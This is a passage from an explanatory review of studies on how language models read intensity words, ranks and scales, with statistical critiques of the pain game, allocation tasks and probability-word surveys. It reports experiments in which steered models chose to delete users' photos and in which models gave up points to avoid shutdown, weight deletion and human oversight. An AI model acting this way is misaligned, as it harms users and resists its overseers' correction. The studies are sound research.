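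Gemma's flat response to verbal pleasure could therefore have at least two causes. The model might represent the strength of the pleasure but not use it when choosing the digit, or it might use the strength but give the extra point more weight than even an exhilarating pleasure. Steering the activations from weak to strong pleasure could help distinguish these. Strong enough steering should eventually make Gemma choose the pleasure in the second case, but have no effect in the first.

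### A pain direction in 25 models

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 models with public weights. The models, which included Gemma 2 9B, came from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters in size.

The researchers wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories described pain, including grief and humiliation as well as physical pain, and five were controls, such as fear and harmless bodily sensations. To get a pain direction for each model, they subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for pain, then removed the patterns that accounted for half of the variation among the controls. The direction separated pain from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on naturally worded sentences that were not used to fit it.

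Sentences about injuries that caused no pain scored below the pain sentences in every model, so the direction responds to more than injury. The direction is separate from other bad feelings partly because of how the researchers built it. Its cosine with a direction for negative emotion was only 0.21, but rose to 0.77 when they built both directions by comparison with neutral sentences.

The study did not test graded labels like "mild" and "intense", but it offers a small clue about "excruciating". The researchers compared each direction with the weights that a model uses to score possible next words, and "excruciating" was among the words that best matched a version of the direction built from template sentences. The models evidently connect the word with pain, but this doesn't show that they rank it above "extremely intense". The study did not include Command R+.

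The researchers did vary the strength of steering along the pain direction, using neutral prompts such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As they increased the strength, the completions first described feeling trapped or lost, then feeling worthless, and finally became repetitive or nonsensical. The models reached these stages at different strengths. This is a graded response to a change inside the model, and words in a prompt might not produce the same change.

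### Steering towards pain and its effect on choices

Tagliabue and colleagues also tested choices in three Qwen 2.5 models, which they had first trained not to deny having feelings. In one test, the 32-billion-parameter model chose between a button that deleted the user's photos and one that did nothing. It chose deletion in 75% of trials when steered towards pain, 59% when steered towards sadness, 13% when steered in random directions and never without steering. When the harmless button turned on a lamp instead, the model chose deletion in 83% of trials with pain steering but 10% with sadness steering.

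These choices don't look like attempts to escape pain. With pain steering, the model chose a free button that promised relief less often, in 56% of trials compared with 86% without steering. The steered model was also asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse. On 52% of prompts it named the harmful button in answer to both questions, so its choices don't show a simple preference for harm.

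The choices also didn't change smoothly with steering strength. At half the usual strength, most stayed close to normal. At one and a half times the usual strength, they depended heavily on which button was listed first. With the deletion button first, the model chose it in 95% of trials at the usual strength but 40% at the higher one. The label hadn't changed, so these shifts in choice rates don't by themselves show that the model misread it.

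The pain direction can also be active without leading to such choices. It was active in conversations where users insulted or manipulated the models. The researchers offered the deletion button in 140 such conversations without steering, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model never chose it first in 560 trials. Deleting someone's photos is an extreme act, so a milder option might have shown an effect.

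Removing the pain direction did not visibly change how 24 of the 25 models replied to hostile users. This is weak evidence that the models don't use the direction, because they seldom expressed distress even before it was removed.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) found a smoother relationship between steering and choice. The models wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and later chose between them. The researchers steered each model towards positive or negative feelings while it processed the text about one zone, then switched the steering off before the choice. In five of seven models, stronger positive steering made that zone more attractive and stronger negative steering made it less attractive, even when the visible text was identical. Steering along random directions, or directions for other contrasts such as large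 versus small, had smaller effects.

A language model's choices can therefore follow a graded internal state. No one has tested whether the pain labels produce such a state, but Gemma 2 9B appears in both the pain game and *The Pain Axis*, so researchers could measure how strongly each of the eight pain prompts activates its pain direction. Tagliabue and colleagues didn't fit that direction to any ranking of labels, so if its activation rose steadily from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", the order would have to come from the model.

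## Turning words such as "slightly" and "drastically" into numbers

A choice between two options shows only whether a label was strong enough to change the answer. A numerical answer also shows which labels the model treats as equal and how far apart it places the rest. Tabach asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to convert ten words of degree into shares of a time budget.

### The allocation task

In a simulated planning system, architects divided their time among three tasks, and the shares had to add up to 100%. Haiku could change the shares by calling a software function with a number. One prompt read "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation", with one of the ten words in place of [WORD]. Another included the current share for innovation and an instruction to "[WORD] increase" it. The starting shares ranged from 0% to 89%.

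Tabach ran each prompt 30 times at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable reply, and 30 times at 0.7. Each temperature had 300 runs without a starting share, 3,000 with one and 10 controls, for a total of 6,620 runs across both temperatures. The control prompts asked for an exact share, and Haiku set it correctly, so any odd numbers in the main experiment come from how it handled the words, not from a faulty function.

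The table shows the assumed order of the words and Haiku's median answers at temperature 0 when the prompt gave no starting share.

| Assumed tier | Words | Median share for innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | slightly, marginally | 50% |
| 2 | somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| 3 | moderately | 45% |
| 4 | considerably, substantially | between 60% and 70% |
| 5 | significantly | between 60% and 70% |
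| 6 (strongest) | drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The ten words produced only five distinct medians. The four weakest words gave 50% in all 120 runs, and "moderately" had a lower median. At temperature 0.7, the words produced six distinct medians, and "moderately" was still too low.

The order is an assumption. Tabach based the tiers loosely on a standard English grammar, but the grammar's lists include only three of the words ("slightly", "somewhat" and "mildly"), and no human participants ranked the words.

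The 50% is also hard to interpret. "Slightly more" describes a change, but Haiku had to name a level without being given the current one. Half may be its default answer to any request for more. Tabach did not test a prompt without a degree word, so we can't tell whether Haiku treated the four words as equally weak or ignored them.

### How a high correlation hides merged labels

The Spearman correlation between the assumed tiers and Haiku's answers was 0.845. A correlation this high doesn't show that the order is nearly correct, because a much cruder system could score higher. If a system gave one share for the five weakest words and a larger share for the five strongest, its answers would have a correlation of 0.88 with the six tiers.

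The correlation is high because 25 of the 45 possible word pairs compare one of the five weakest words with one of the five strongest, and Haiku got all of those right. Among the five weakest words alone, the correlation between tiers and medians is −0.75, because the only difference in their medians runs opposite to the tiers.

Tabach reports a p-value below 0.001 but warns that repeated runs of the same word are not independent. At temperature 0, most of the 30 runs for each word give the same answer, so the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 300. With ten observations, a correlation of 0.845 has a p-value of about 0.002, so the rough order is unlikely to be due to chance.

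### The effect of the starting share

The words separated much better when the prompt told Haiku that the starting share was low. At starting shares of 0% and 5%, the median for the strong words (tiers 4 to 6) was about 40 percentage points above the median for the others. At starting shares up to 10%, the correlation with the assumed order was above 0.91. The first prompt didn't give a starting share, which probably caused some of the trouble with it.

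As the starting share rose, the gap shrank to 5 points at 50% and disappeared at 75%, where all ten words had a median of 80%. The 100% limit did not force this result, because "drastically" could have raised the share to 95%. Smaller changes are reasonable when there is less room, but making the same change for every word is not.

The results at low starting shares show that Haiku can tell "slightly" from "drastically". Its response is flat at 75%, so a researcher who tested only that starting share might conclude that it can't.

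Tabach also reports that the starting share explained 78% of the variation in the ranked answers, compared with 8% for the word. This comparison makes the effect of context look larger than it is, because each answer is a final share, which depends arithmetically on the starting share. Even a model that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 10 for "drastically" would give answers that mostly followed the starting share. The shrinking gap between weak and strong words is better evidence that context changed how Haiku used them.

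### The break at 89%

With a starting share of 89%, Haiku sometimes did nothing. These are the results at temperature 0:

| Words | Runs in which Haiku changed the share |
|---|---|
| The five weakest words, up to "moderately" | 150 of 150 |
| Considerably, substantially, significantly | 0 of 90 |
| Dramatically | 1 of 30 |
| Drastically | 28 of 30 |

The weak words led to small increases. When Haiku left the shares unchanged, it typically replied that they had to add up to 100%. Tabach suggests that most strong words implied an increase too large to fit within that total, while "drastically" worked like "as much as possible". But the median share after "drastically" was 91.2%, an increase of only 2.2 points, when the 100% limit alone would have allowed 11.

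This resembles Command R+'s reversal at "excruciating" in the pain game, where one strong word also produced the kind of response otherwise seen with weak words.

But Haiku's break doesn't seem to come from misreading "drastically". With no starting share, Haiku's median for the word was 70%, the same as for "dramatically" and well above the weak words. There is no similar check on how Command R+ reads "excruciating". The order of the words also matters less here, because Tabach placed "drastically" and "dramatically" in the same tier. Haiku was also close to a fixed limit, and the pain game has no such limit.

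Claude 3 Opus may be a closer match. Its refusals fell sharply at "excruciating" pain, so there too the word affected whether the model acted at all. Haiku's behaviour shows that a model can treat a word as strong in one prompt and still produce a reversal with it in another, but it doesn't explain either reversal in the pain game.

### Probability words and human readings

People might also give "slightly" and "somewhat" the same number, but we can't tell without a human comparison. Researchers have made this comparison for probability words, and people do give some of those the same number. In the survey medians listed in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), "likely", "probably" and "probable" are all 70%, while "little chance" and "improbable" are both 10%. So a model that gives two labels the same number hasn't necessarily misunderstood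 them.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven words. They compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did and almost exactly matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People also disagree among themselves about this word, with some answers near 0 and others near 50.

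The models also placed opposites more symmetrically than people did. If "likely" and "unlikely" were equally far from 50, their numbers would add up to 100. The human averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number that word or phrase stands for. The error is the distance between the two numbers. A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25.

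Some error is unavoidable if a model returns only k different numbers. At best, those numbers are the midpoints of k equal intervals, each 100/k wide. A random number in an interval is on average a quarter of the width from its midpoint, so

smallest possible average error = (1/4) × (100/k) = 25/k

The table compares this minimum with the actual error for some of the models.

| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
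|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Haiku's error was more than twice that of the larger Claude models, and a small set of numbers can't explain it. The merging that Tabach found may therefore be weaker in larger models, but this is a guess until someone gives them the allocation task. Tabach plans to give the task to several other models.

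Asking for an explanation usually made a model's numbers more consistent, but they still differed from human readings. In one explained answer, GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance, so a wrong number can mean that the model misunderstood the question rather than the word.

### Words that end up in the wrong place

In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked four models about medical risks (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025). The models came close to the human averages on "likely" but not on "usual". Those human averages come from a review of earlier studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. The table gives the average percentage for seven of the ten words, ordered by the human averages.

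| Word | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 17.6 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| Unlikely | 17.7 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| Possible | 43.3 | 24.7 | 55.5 | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| Common | 58.7 | 38.5 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 16.5 |
| Likely | 71.9 | 67.5 | 74.2 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| Usual | 75.4 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 15.1 |
| Very likely | 84.3 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 82.8 | 79.0 |

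Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "usual" almost the same number as "uncommon", which is hard to justify in ordinary English. Its choices had changed more cleanly with the pain labels than any other model's, so a model that handles one set of words well may not handle another well. Its low number for "common" is easier to explain, because the model may have partly followed European Commission guidelines, which define a common side effect as one that affects 1% to 10% of patients. The guidelines do not cover "usual".

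GPT-4o ranked "usual" three places too low, but its order for all ten words still has a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the human order, which makes the mistake easier to miss.

A more serious illness or an anxious question also significantly changed the number in 33 of 40 combinations of model and word. When Jackson and colleagues didn't insist on a number, GPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of an answer without a number by 4.6. A researcher who analysed only the numbers would miss part of the effect, as with Haiku at 89%.

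### Correct order, different spacing

An older comparison shows that a model can rank phrases in the same order as people do but place them much closer together. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's median for "highly likely" matched the human median of 90%, but its median for "likely" was 15 points above the human median of 70%. The gap between the two phrases was therefore about 5 points for GPT-4, compared with 20 for people.

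*When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (Ballon, 2026), an article from the researchers' university about the published study, reports that models and people differed significantly on 13 of 17 phrases. In the 2024 preprint, the count for GPT-4 was 12.

Tang and colleagues also reversed the task. GPT-4 saw 20 measurements and had to choose the phrase that best described the chance of the next one falling in a given range. It kept choosing the same phrase as the chance rose, and one of the consistency scores gave credit for this because the answers never moved in the wrong direction. GPT-4 did much worse on a stricter score that gave no credit for such answers.

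### Belief and use

A model's own beliefs can also change the number it gives a word. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) told ten models and 94 people that a named speaker thought a statement was "likely", for example, and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. When the statements were impossible to check, such as one about how many pets someone's boss has, most models agreed with the most common human answers better than individual people did.

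The six best models gave the same word a number that was on average 7 points lower in false statements of fact than in true ones. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People's answers changed much less. The models seem to have mixed their own view of the statement with the speaker's. Something similar could happen in the pain game if a model doubts that it can feel pain, but these results don't test that.

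Models may also use a phrase in a way that doesn't match the number they give it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o answer science questions and state its confidence in words. For each phrase, they then found the number that best predicted whether the answers were correct. The number for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85 in human ratings, and the number for "almost certain" was lower than the one for "I think".

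These numbers describe how reliable GPT-4o's answers were when it used a phrase, which can differ from the number it gives when asked what the phrase means. When Jackson and colleagues asked it directly, it put "very likely" at 77%. The fitted numbers are rough because they rest on 300 questions per dataset, and the fitted value of exactly 0 for "likely" is not a believable meaning. But the gap for "very likely" is large enough to suggest that a model can give a sensible number for a phrase without using the phrase that way in its own answers.

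## Replacing intensity words with ranks from 0 to 10

Researchers who doubt that models interpret intensity labels correctly can replace the labels with numbers. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck did this in *Beyond Mimicry* (November 2025), partly because they believed that models in the pain game had misread the labels. They kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with six consequences specific to AI systems, such as shutdown and free time, and gave the strength of each as a rank from 0 to 10.

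### The six consequences

As before, option 3 earns one point more than option 2. Free time, the only consequence meant to be attractive, comes with option 2, while the other five consequences come with option 3. The table shows how the prompts explain the ends of each scale.

| Consequence | Rank 0 | Rank 10 | What the rank seems to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the model's weights | No possibility of deletion | "100", presumably 100% | Probability |
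| Shutdown | No shutdown time | Longest shutdown imaginable | Duration |
| Human oversight | No oversight time | Longest oversight time imaginable | Duration |
| Capability restriction | No shutdown time | Longest shutdown imaginable | Unclear |
| Reduction in GPU power | No reduction | Worst reduction imaginable | Extent, or possibly duration |
| Free time | No leisure time | Longest time block | Duration |

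The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and GPUs are the chips it runs on.

Eight models played the game: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3 Opus, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The newest dated from 2025, and all three companies have since released stronger models. Each of the 48 pairs of a model and a consequence had 550 runs, 50 at each of the 11 ranks.

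Rank 0 is a useful addition because it keeps all the prompt's wording about the consequence but sets the amount to nothing. A model that understands this should take the points. Keeling and colleagues started their numeric pain scale at 1, and their control was a separate prompt that left out the pain.

### What "ranked 4" means

Ranks are easier to put in order than intensity words, but a model can know that 4 is more than 3 without knowing what it would get more of.

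The ranks are easiest to interpret in the deletion prompt, which describes "a chance ranked" 4 "on a scale of 0-10 that your weights will be deleted". Since 0 means no possibility and 10 apparently means certainty, rank 4 is most naturally a 40% chance. The severity of deletion is the same at every rank. Mikaelson and colleagues also read the scale this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points up to rank 4 and stopped at rank 5, which they describe as avoiding deletion once its possibility reaches 50%.

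For shutdown, the ranks measure time, and the top rank is "the longest shutdown imaginable". If that is a year, rank 4 might mean about five months, but if it is forever, four tenths of it is undefined. Two models could put the ranks in the same order but treat them as very different lengths of time, so a difference between their switch points might reflect those lengths rather than how strongly the models avoid shutdown. Comparing switch points within one model raises the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a switch point of 4.5 for deletion and 3.0 for shutdown, but this doesn't mean that it avoids shutdown more strongly, because the deletion ranks measure probability and the shutdown ranks measure time.

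The capability prompt appears to contain a copying error. The threatened penalty is "a interval of capability restriction" in which the model loses tools such as internet search, but the prompt defines the ranks by shutdown time. It is therefore unclear whether rank 4 refers to the restriction or to a shutdown that the prompt mentions nowhere else.

Even the word "ranked" is awkward, because in ordinary English the item ranked 1 is the top one. The stated ends of the scale should make the direction clear, but a model might not rely on them.

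### How the researchers classified the choices

Mikaelson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each pair, with the rank predicting whether the model took the points. They then used three other measures:

- The behavioural range is the highest choice rate at any rank minus the lowest.
- Cohen's d is the difference between the average rates at ranks 0–5 and ranks 6–10, divided by a measure of how much the rates vary within those two groups.
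- The transition type describes the shape of the change. A gradual transition never changes direction and has steps of similar size. A binary switch never changes direction and has at least one jump of more than 30 percentage points. Minimal change means that no step reaches 5 points. Everything else is unstable.

These measures put each pair into one of four tiers:

| Tier | Main requirements | Pairs |
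|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Significant slope, d above 0.8, gradual transition | 1 (2.1%) |
| Threshold-based | Significant slope, d above 0.5, gradual transition or binary switch | 4 (8.3%) |
| Weak | Significant slope, d above 0.2, any transition type | 17 (35.4%) |
| No trade-off | Anything else, including very small changes | 26 (54.2%) |

The slope was significant for 23 pairs, but only the five in the top two tiers, or 10.4% of all pairs, count as coherent preferences. The paper also gives a figure of 8.3%, which leaves out the adaptive pair. The text gives 15 significant pairs with a switch point between 0 and 10, but the regression table contains 16.

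Gemini 2.5 Pro with capability restriction is the only adaptive pair, so the smoothest result in the study came from the prompt with the mistaken scale. Gemini may have treated the rank as a general measure of badness without working out what it measured. Three of the four threshold-based pairs involved deletion. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that deletion's severity may explain this, but the deletion prompt is also the only one whose ranks convert into a familiar quantity.

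Cohen's d is a poor measure of these responses because it depends on the rank at which a model switches its choice, and it can be large even when the change is small. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the deletion option only at rank 0, where it carried no risk, and its d is 0.58. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched just as sharply between ranks 4 and 5, and its d is 2.89. GPT-5's rate for GPU reduction varied by only 6 percentage points across all 11 ranks, but its d is 3.18 because the change was steady.

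### Rank 0 as a comprehension check

The regression results can be turned into a comprehension check by working out how often a model took the points at rank 0. For GPT-4o and shutdown, the slope β₁ is −0.40 and the switch point is −5.56. The switch point equals −β₀/β₁, so

β₀ = −(−0.40) × (−5.56) = −2.22

and the probability of taking the points at rank 0 is

P = 1/(1 + e^(2.22)) ≈ 0.10

GPT-4o gave up a point about 90% of the time to avoid a shutdown that the prompt defined as lasting no time. In the earlier control without pain or pleasure, it took the points in all 50 runs.

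A fitted curve can be wrong at its ends, so it helps to check this against the raw choices. A logistic fit reproduces both the total number of option 3 choices and their average rank. This one implies about 15 such choices in 550 runs, at an average rank of about 2. Even if all 15 had been at rank 0, the rate there would have been only 30%, and the average rank shows that some were at higher ranks. The behavioural range, calculated from the raw rates, is 0.28, which also rules out a high rate at rank 0.

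The same calculation gives very different results for other pairs. In every row of this table, a model that understood the prompt and chose answers to earn points should be close to 100%.

| Model and consequence | Slope | Switch point | Fitted rate of taking the points at rank 0 | Behavioural range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, deletion | −0.95 | 3.89 | 98% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shutdown | −1.17 | 2.99 | 97% | 1.00 |
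| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shutdown | −1.70 | 0.49 | 70% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus, free time | −0.33 | −3.31 | 25% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, free time | −0.62 | −3.46 | 10% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, shutdown | −0.40 | −5.56 | 10% | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shutdown | 0.16 (not significant) | 27.48 | 1% | 0.10 |

The fitted rates are approximate. Gemini's true rate at rank 0 was probably about 84%, since its rates varied by that much and nearly all of its option 3 choices were at the lowest ranks. But corrections like this would not fix the last three rows.

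Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were flat because the model was insensitive to the trade-offs or had preference thresholds outside the range tested. But it almost never took the points for shutdown, even when the shutdown lasted no time, and its fitted rates at rank 0 were 2% to 4% for deletion, capability restriction and GPU reduction. The model may not have followed the game at all, in which case its choices are not evidence of how strongly it prefers to avoid these outcomes.

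GPT-4o's failure is harder to explain as a general misunderstanding, because the model handled rank 0 correctly for deletion. The wording of the shutdown prompt may be the cause. It says that the model "will experience a interval of shutdown" and describes a "complete turn off of all infrastructure hosting you", then adds at rank 0 that the interval has no length. A model that reacts to the first part may overlook the zero, much as Claude 3 Opus seemed to react to particular phrases about pleasure.

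A model could also understand that zero means no inconvenience but refuse because it distrusts the offer. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to decide whether a user should accept money for an inconvenience. Each model was reluctant to accept money for zero inconvenience in at least one scenario, and some turned down €1,000 for waiting 0 minutes. When asked why, the models often replied that being paid for no wait was suspicious. People can be wary of free offers too. When the models had to reason before answering, this reluctance disappeared in two and shrank considerably in three others.

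A failure at rank 0 therefore suggests a problem but doesn't identify its cause. Passing is also limited evidence, because a model can recognise that 0 means zero intensity while confusing the ranks above it. The control is still valuable because it reveals choices that can't be a response to the size of the consequence. *EconEvals* (2025) takes a related approach to economic decisions. It measures how a model trades off two goals, and also reports a competency score from a similar task with only one goal and a reliability score for how consistent the tendency is.

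### A reversal between ranks 1 and 2

Removing the intensity words did not remove the reversals. The clearest one involves Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPU reduction, for which the paper reports a slope of −1.16, a switch point of 1.42, a range of 1.00, a Cohen's d of 0.9129 and an unstable transition. These figures are enough to work out the choices:

1. The fitted curve implies about 100 choices of option 3, at an average rank of about 1.
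2. A d of 0.9129 is exactly what results if the model takes the points in every run at two of the ranks from 0 to 5 and never takes them at any other rank.
3. The only two different ranks with an average of 1 are 0 and 2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore almost certainly took the points in all 50 runs at rank 0, in none at rank 1, in all 50 at rank 2 and in none at any higher rank. It gave up a point to avoid the smallest reduction in GPU power but accepted the next smallest. This reversal is as sharp as Command R+'s at "excruciating" pain, and the prompt contains no intensity word that the model could have misread.

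It also seems repeatable. Mikaelson and colleagues ran the game again, with 10 runs per rank and an added sentence saying that this was the final round. For GPU reduction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same d and range as before, an unstable transition, and almost the same slope and switch point.

The wording "ranked 1" may be part of the cause, as it may have been for Command R+ in the numeric pleasure game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have read a reduction "ranked 1" as serious, although it is then odd that it accepted rank 2 so readily. A simple test would be to replace "ranked 1" with "a 10% reduction".

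The final-round version tested whether models avoid shutdown or deletion only because these would stop them from earning points in later rounds. Mikaelson and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the avoidance should weaken when there are no later rounds. GPT-5's aversion to capability restriction was no longer statistically significant, but this version had only a fifth of the runs, so this is weak evidence of a change. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch points mostly stayed about the same. GPT-4o's switch point for oversight fell from 7.3 to 3.8, so it gave up the points at much lower ranks than before. The final round doesn't make oversight more unpleasant, so even if the ranks have a stable meaning, the rank at which a model switches can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt.

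### Noise and the rule for stability

The transition was unstable for 22 of the 48 pairs (45.8%), and Mikaelson and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lack unified preferences. But chance alone will often move the choice rate in the wrong direction by a single run at one of the ten steps, and that is enough for a transition to count as unstable, unless every step is small enough to count as minimal change.

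Suppose that a model has the same true rate of one half at two neighbouring ranks. In samples of 50, the two observed rates are equal with probability

P(tie) = C(100, 50)/2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 items from 100. The remaining 92% divides equally between the two orders, so the rates will appear in the wrong order in about 46% of samples. If the true rate falls from 60% to 55%, as it should when a consequence gets worse, the observed rate will still rise about 27% of the time.

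These chances add up over ten steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro with capability restriction was the only adaptive pair. By a rough calculation, a model whose true rates lay exactly on that pair's fitted curve would still show at least one step in the wrong direction in about two out of three experiments. If the researchers had run the experiment again, they might well have classed the study's best result as unstable.

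The low count of coherent pairs depends on this rule. All 17 weak pairs met the statistical requirements for the threshold-based tier, a significant slope and a d above 0.5, but missed that tier because their transitions were unstable. For some of these pairs, the true preferences may have changed steadily with rank, and a little sampling noise may have made the transitions unstable.

Noise can't explain every unstable pair, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's sequence of 50, 0 and 50 for GPU reduction, which couldn't come from a true steady decline. A strict rule treats that reversal the same as a one-run fluctuation, so the 45.8% figure doesn't show how many pairs had a real reversal. A test that accounts for sampling error would separate real reversals from noise.

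The classification also appears to err in the other direction at least once. It labels Claude Opus 4.1's response to oversight as minimal change, although the range is 0.48, or 48 percentage points. If no step were as large as 5 points, the rate would have to move almost 5 points in the same direction at every step to cover that range, and Cohen's d would be above 3. The reported d is 0.58, which is the value for a model that departs from its usual choice at a single low rank, so the rate probably jumped by nearly 50 points at that rank.

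### A strict rule with trend tests beside it

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, also used a strict rule but reported other measures alongside it. They took 100 statements, such as one about a person being happy for ten minutes, and had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. They then asked models to choose between each step and each of 30 unrelated statements, with 20 trials per comparison. A coherent model should choose a step at least as often as the one below it.

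When two steps of the same ladder appeared side by side, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When the steps were compared with unrelated statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves never fell. Ajayi and colleagues call the requirement that a curve never fall "deliberately unforgiving", so they added two gentler measures. The first fits the closest curve that never changes direction, which explained 93% of the variation in the choice rates on average. The second, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, checks for a trend across the ordered steps and found a significant one in 77.2% of the curves. Most curves therefore moved in a consistent direction overall, even when they contained a dip.

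Sampling noise is less likely to explain these dips than those in the ranked game. The models ran at temperature 0, which leaves little randomness in their answers, and Ajayi and colleagues report that most choice rates were close to 0 or 1. In an example from MINT Lab's online summary, *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death. The model chose the happiness less often when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the person's happiest level so far to an even higher one.

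The strict rule is also flawed because a flat curve passes it. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, with 80.1% of its curves never falling, but only 58.0% showed a significant trend. Its average curve was notably flat, so some of its passes probably came from comparisons in which it gave the same answer at every step. For GLM-4.5 Base, a text predictor without the later training that makes a model an assistant, only 10.1% of curves passed, although 87.4% had a significant trend. The researchers scored this model from its probabilities instead of its answers, and probabilities can dip by amounts too small to change an answer.

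### Minutes, kilometres and euros

A rank leaves the model to imagine the amount. An experimenter can avoid this by stating a quantity with a unit, as Cedro and colleagues did when they set money against a user's comfort. Their prompts offered a reward for one of four inconveniences:

- waiting some number of extra minutes for an appointment
- walking some number of kilometres to a new location
- waiting some number of extra minutes for food while hungry
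- receiving an electric shock at some percentage of the user's pain tolerance

The rewards ranged from €0.10 to €1,000. Each model answered yes or no on the user's behalf, five times for each combination of reward and inconvenience. The six models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Newer models have since replaced all six.

Cedro and colleagues describe the boundaries between acceptance and refusal as mostly sharp and monotonic. Models were usually more willing to accept when offered more money and less willing when the inconvenience was larger. The researchers judged this from plots rather than with a formal test, and each acceptance rate comes from only five runs, so it can only be a multiple of 20%. But the plots cover many combinations, so a clear boundary across them is better evidence than any single rate.

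There were exceptions. Some models refused rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 after accepting smaller ones, even though the order of the amounts is clear. DeepSeek-V3 did this for waiting and Llama for hunger. Gemini gave noisy answers about pain and Mixtral refused every shock, so the least regular results came from the scenario with the least concrete unit. Other factors, such as safety training, may also have contributed to the irregular results for pain.

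Concrete quantities make it possible to compare answers across scenarios. Walking 5 kilometres takes about an hour, so a model might ask for similar amounts for the walk and for an hour's wait. These are the rewards at which each model accepted half the time:

| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 |
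| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 |

Cedro and colleagues say GPT-4o is the only model with considerably different prices. Its price for walking is about four times its price for waiting, but Gemini's is about thirteen times its price for waiting. We can't compare "shutdown ranked 4" and "oversight ranked 4" this way, because neither rank corresponds to a known amount of time.

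The prices varied with the prompt even though the units were clear. Llama's price for an hour's wait was €0.96 when the prompt was in English, but it rejected every reward up to €1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese. Changing the prompt to the first person lowered GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49 and raised DeepSeek-V3's from €1.82 to €4.41. An hour is the same length in all of these prompts, so the differences must come from how the models valued the wait or responded to the wording, not from uncertainty about how long it was.

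## Answer options and self-ratings in questionnaires

In a questionnaire, the model has to answer with an intensity label. The most common format is the Likert item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who described his method in 1932. The respondent reads a statement such as "I stay calm under pressure" and picks one of several ordered options, often from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Researchers usually number the options as well, so a reply of "2" can be interpreted only by checking the label beside it. A model can misjudge how strong "somewhat agree" is or confuse the two ends of the scale.

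### Reversed scales and reversed items

Researchers can look for these mistakes by turning the scale around. On a scale numbered 1 to K, the option that was x becomes

x′ = K + 1 − x

Reversing a seven-point scale on which 1 means "strongly agree" changes the meaning of 1 to "strongly disagree" and moves "somewhat agree" from 2 to 6. A respondent who understands the options should keep the same words and change the number.

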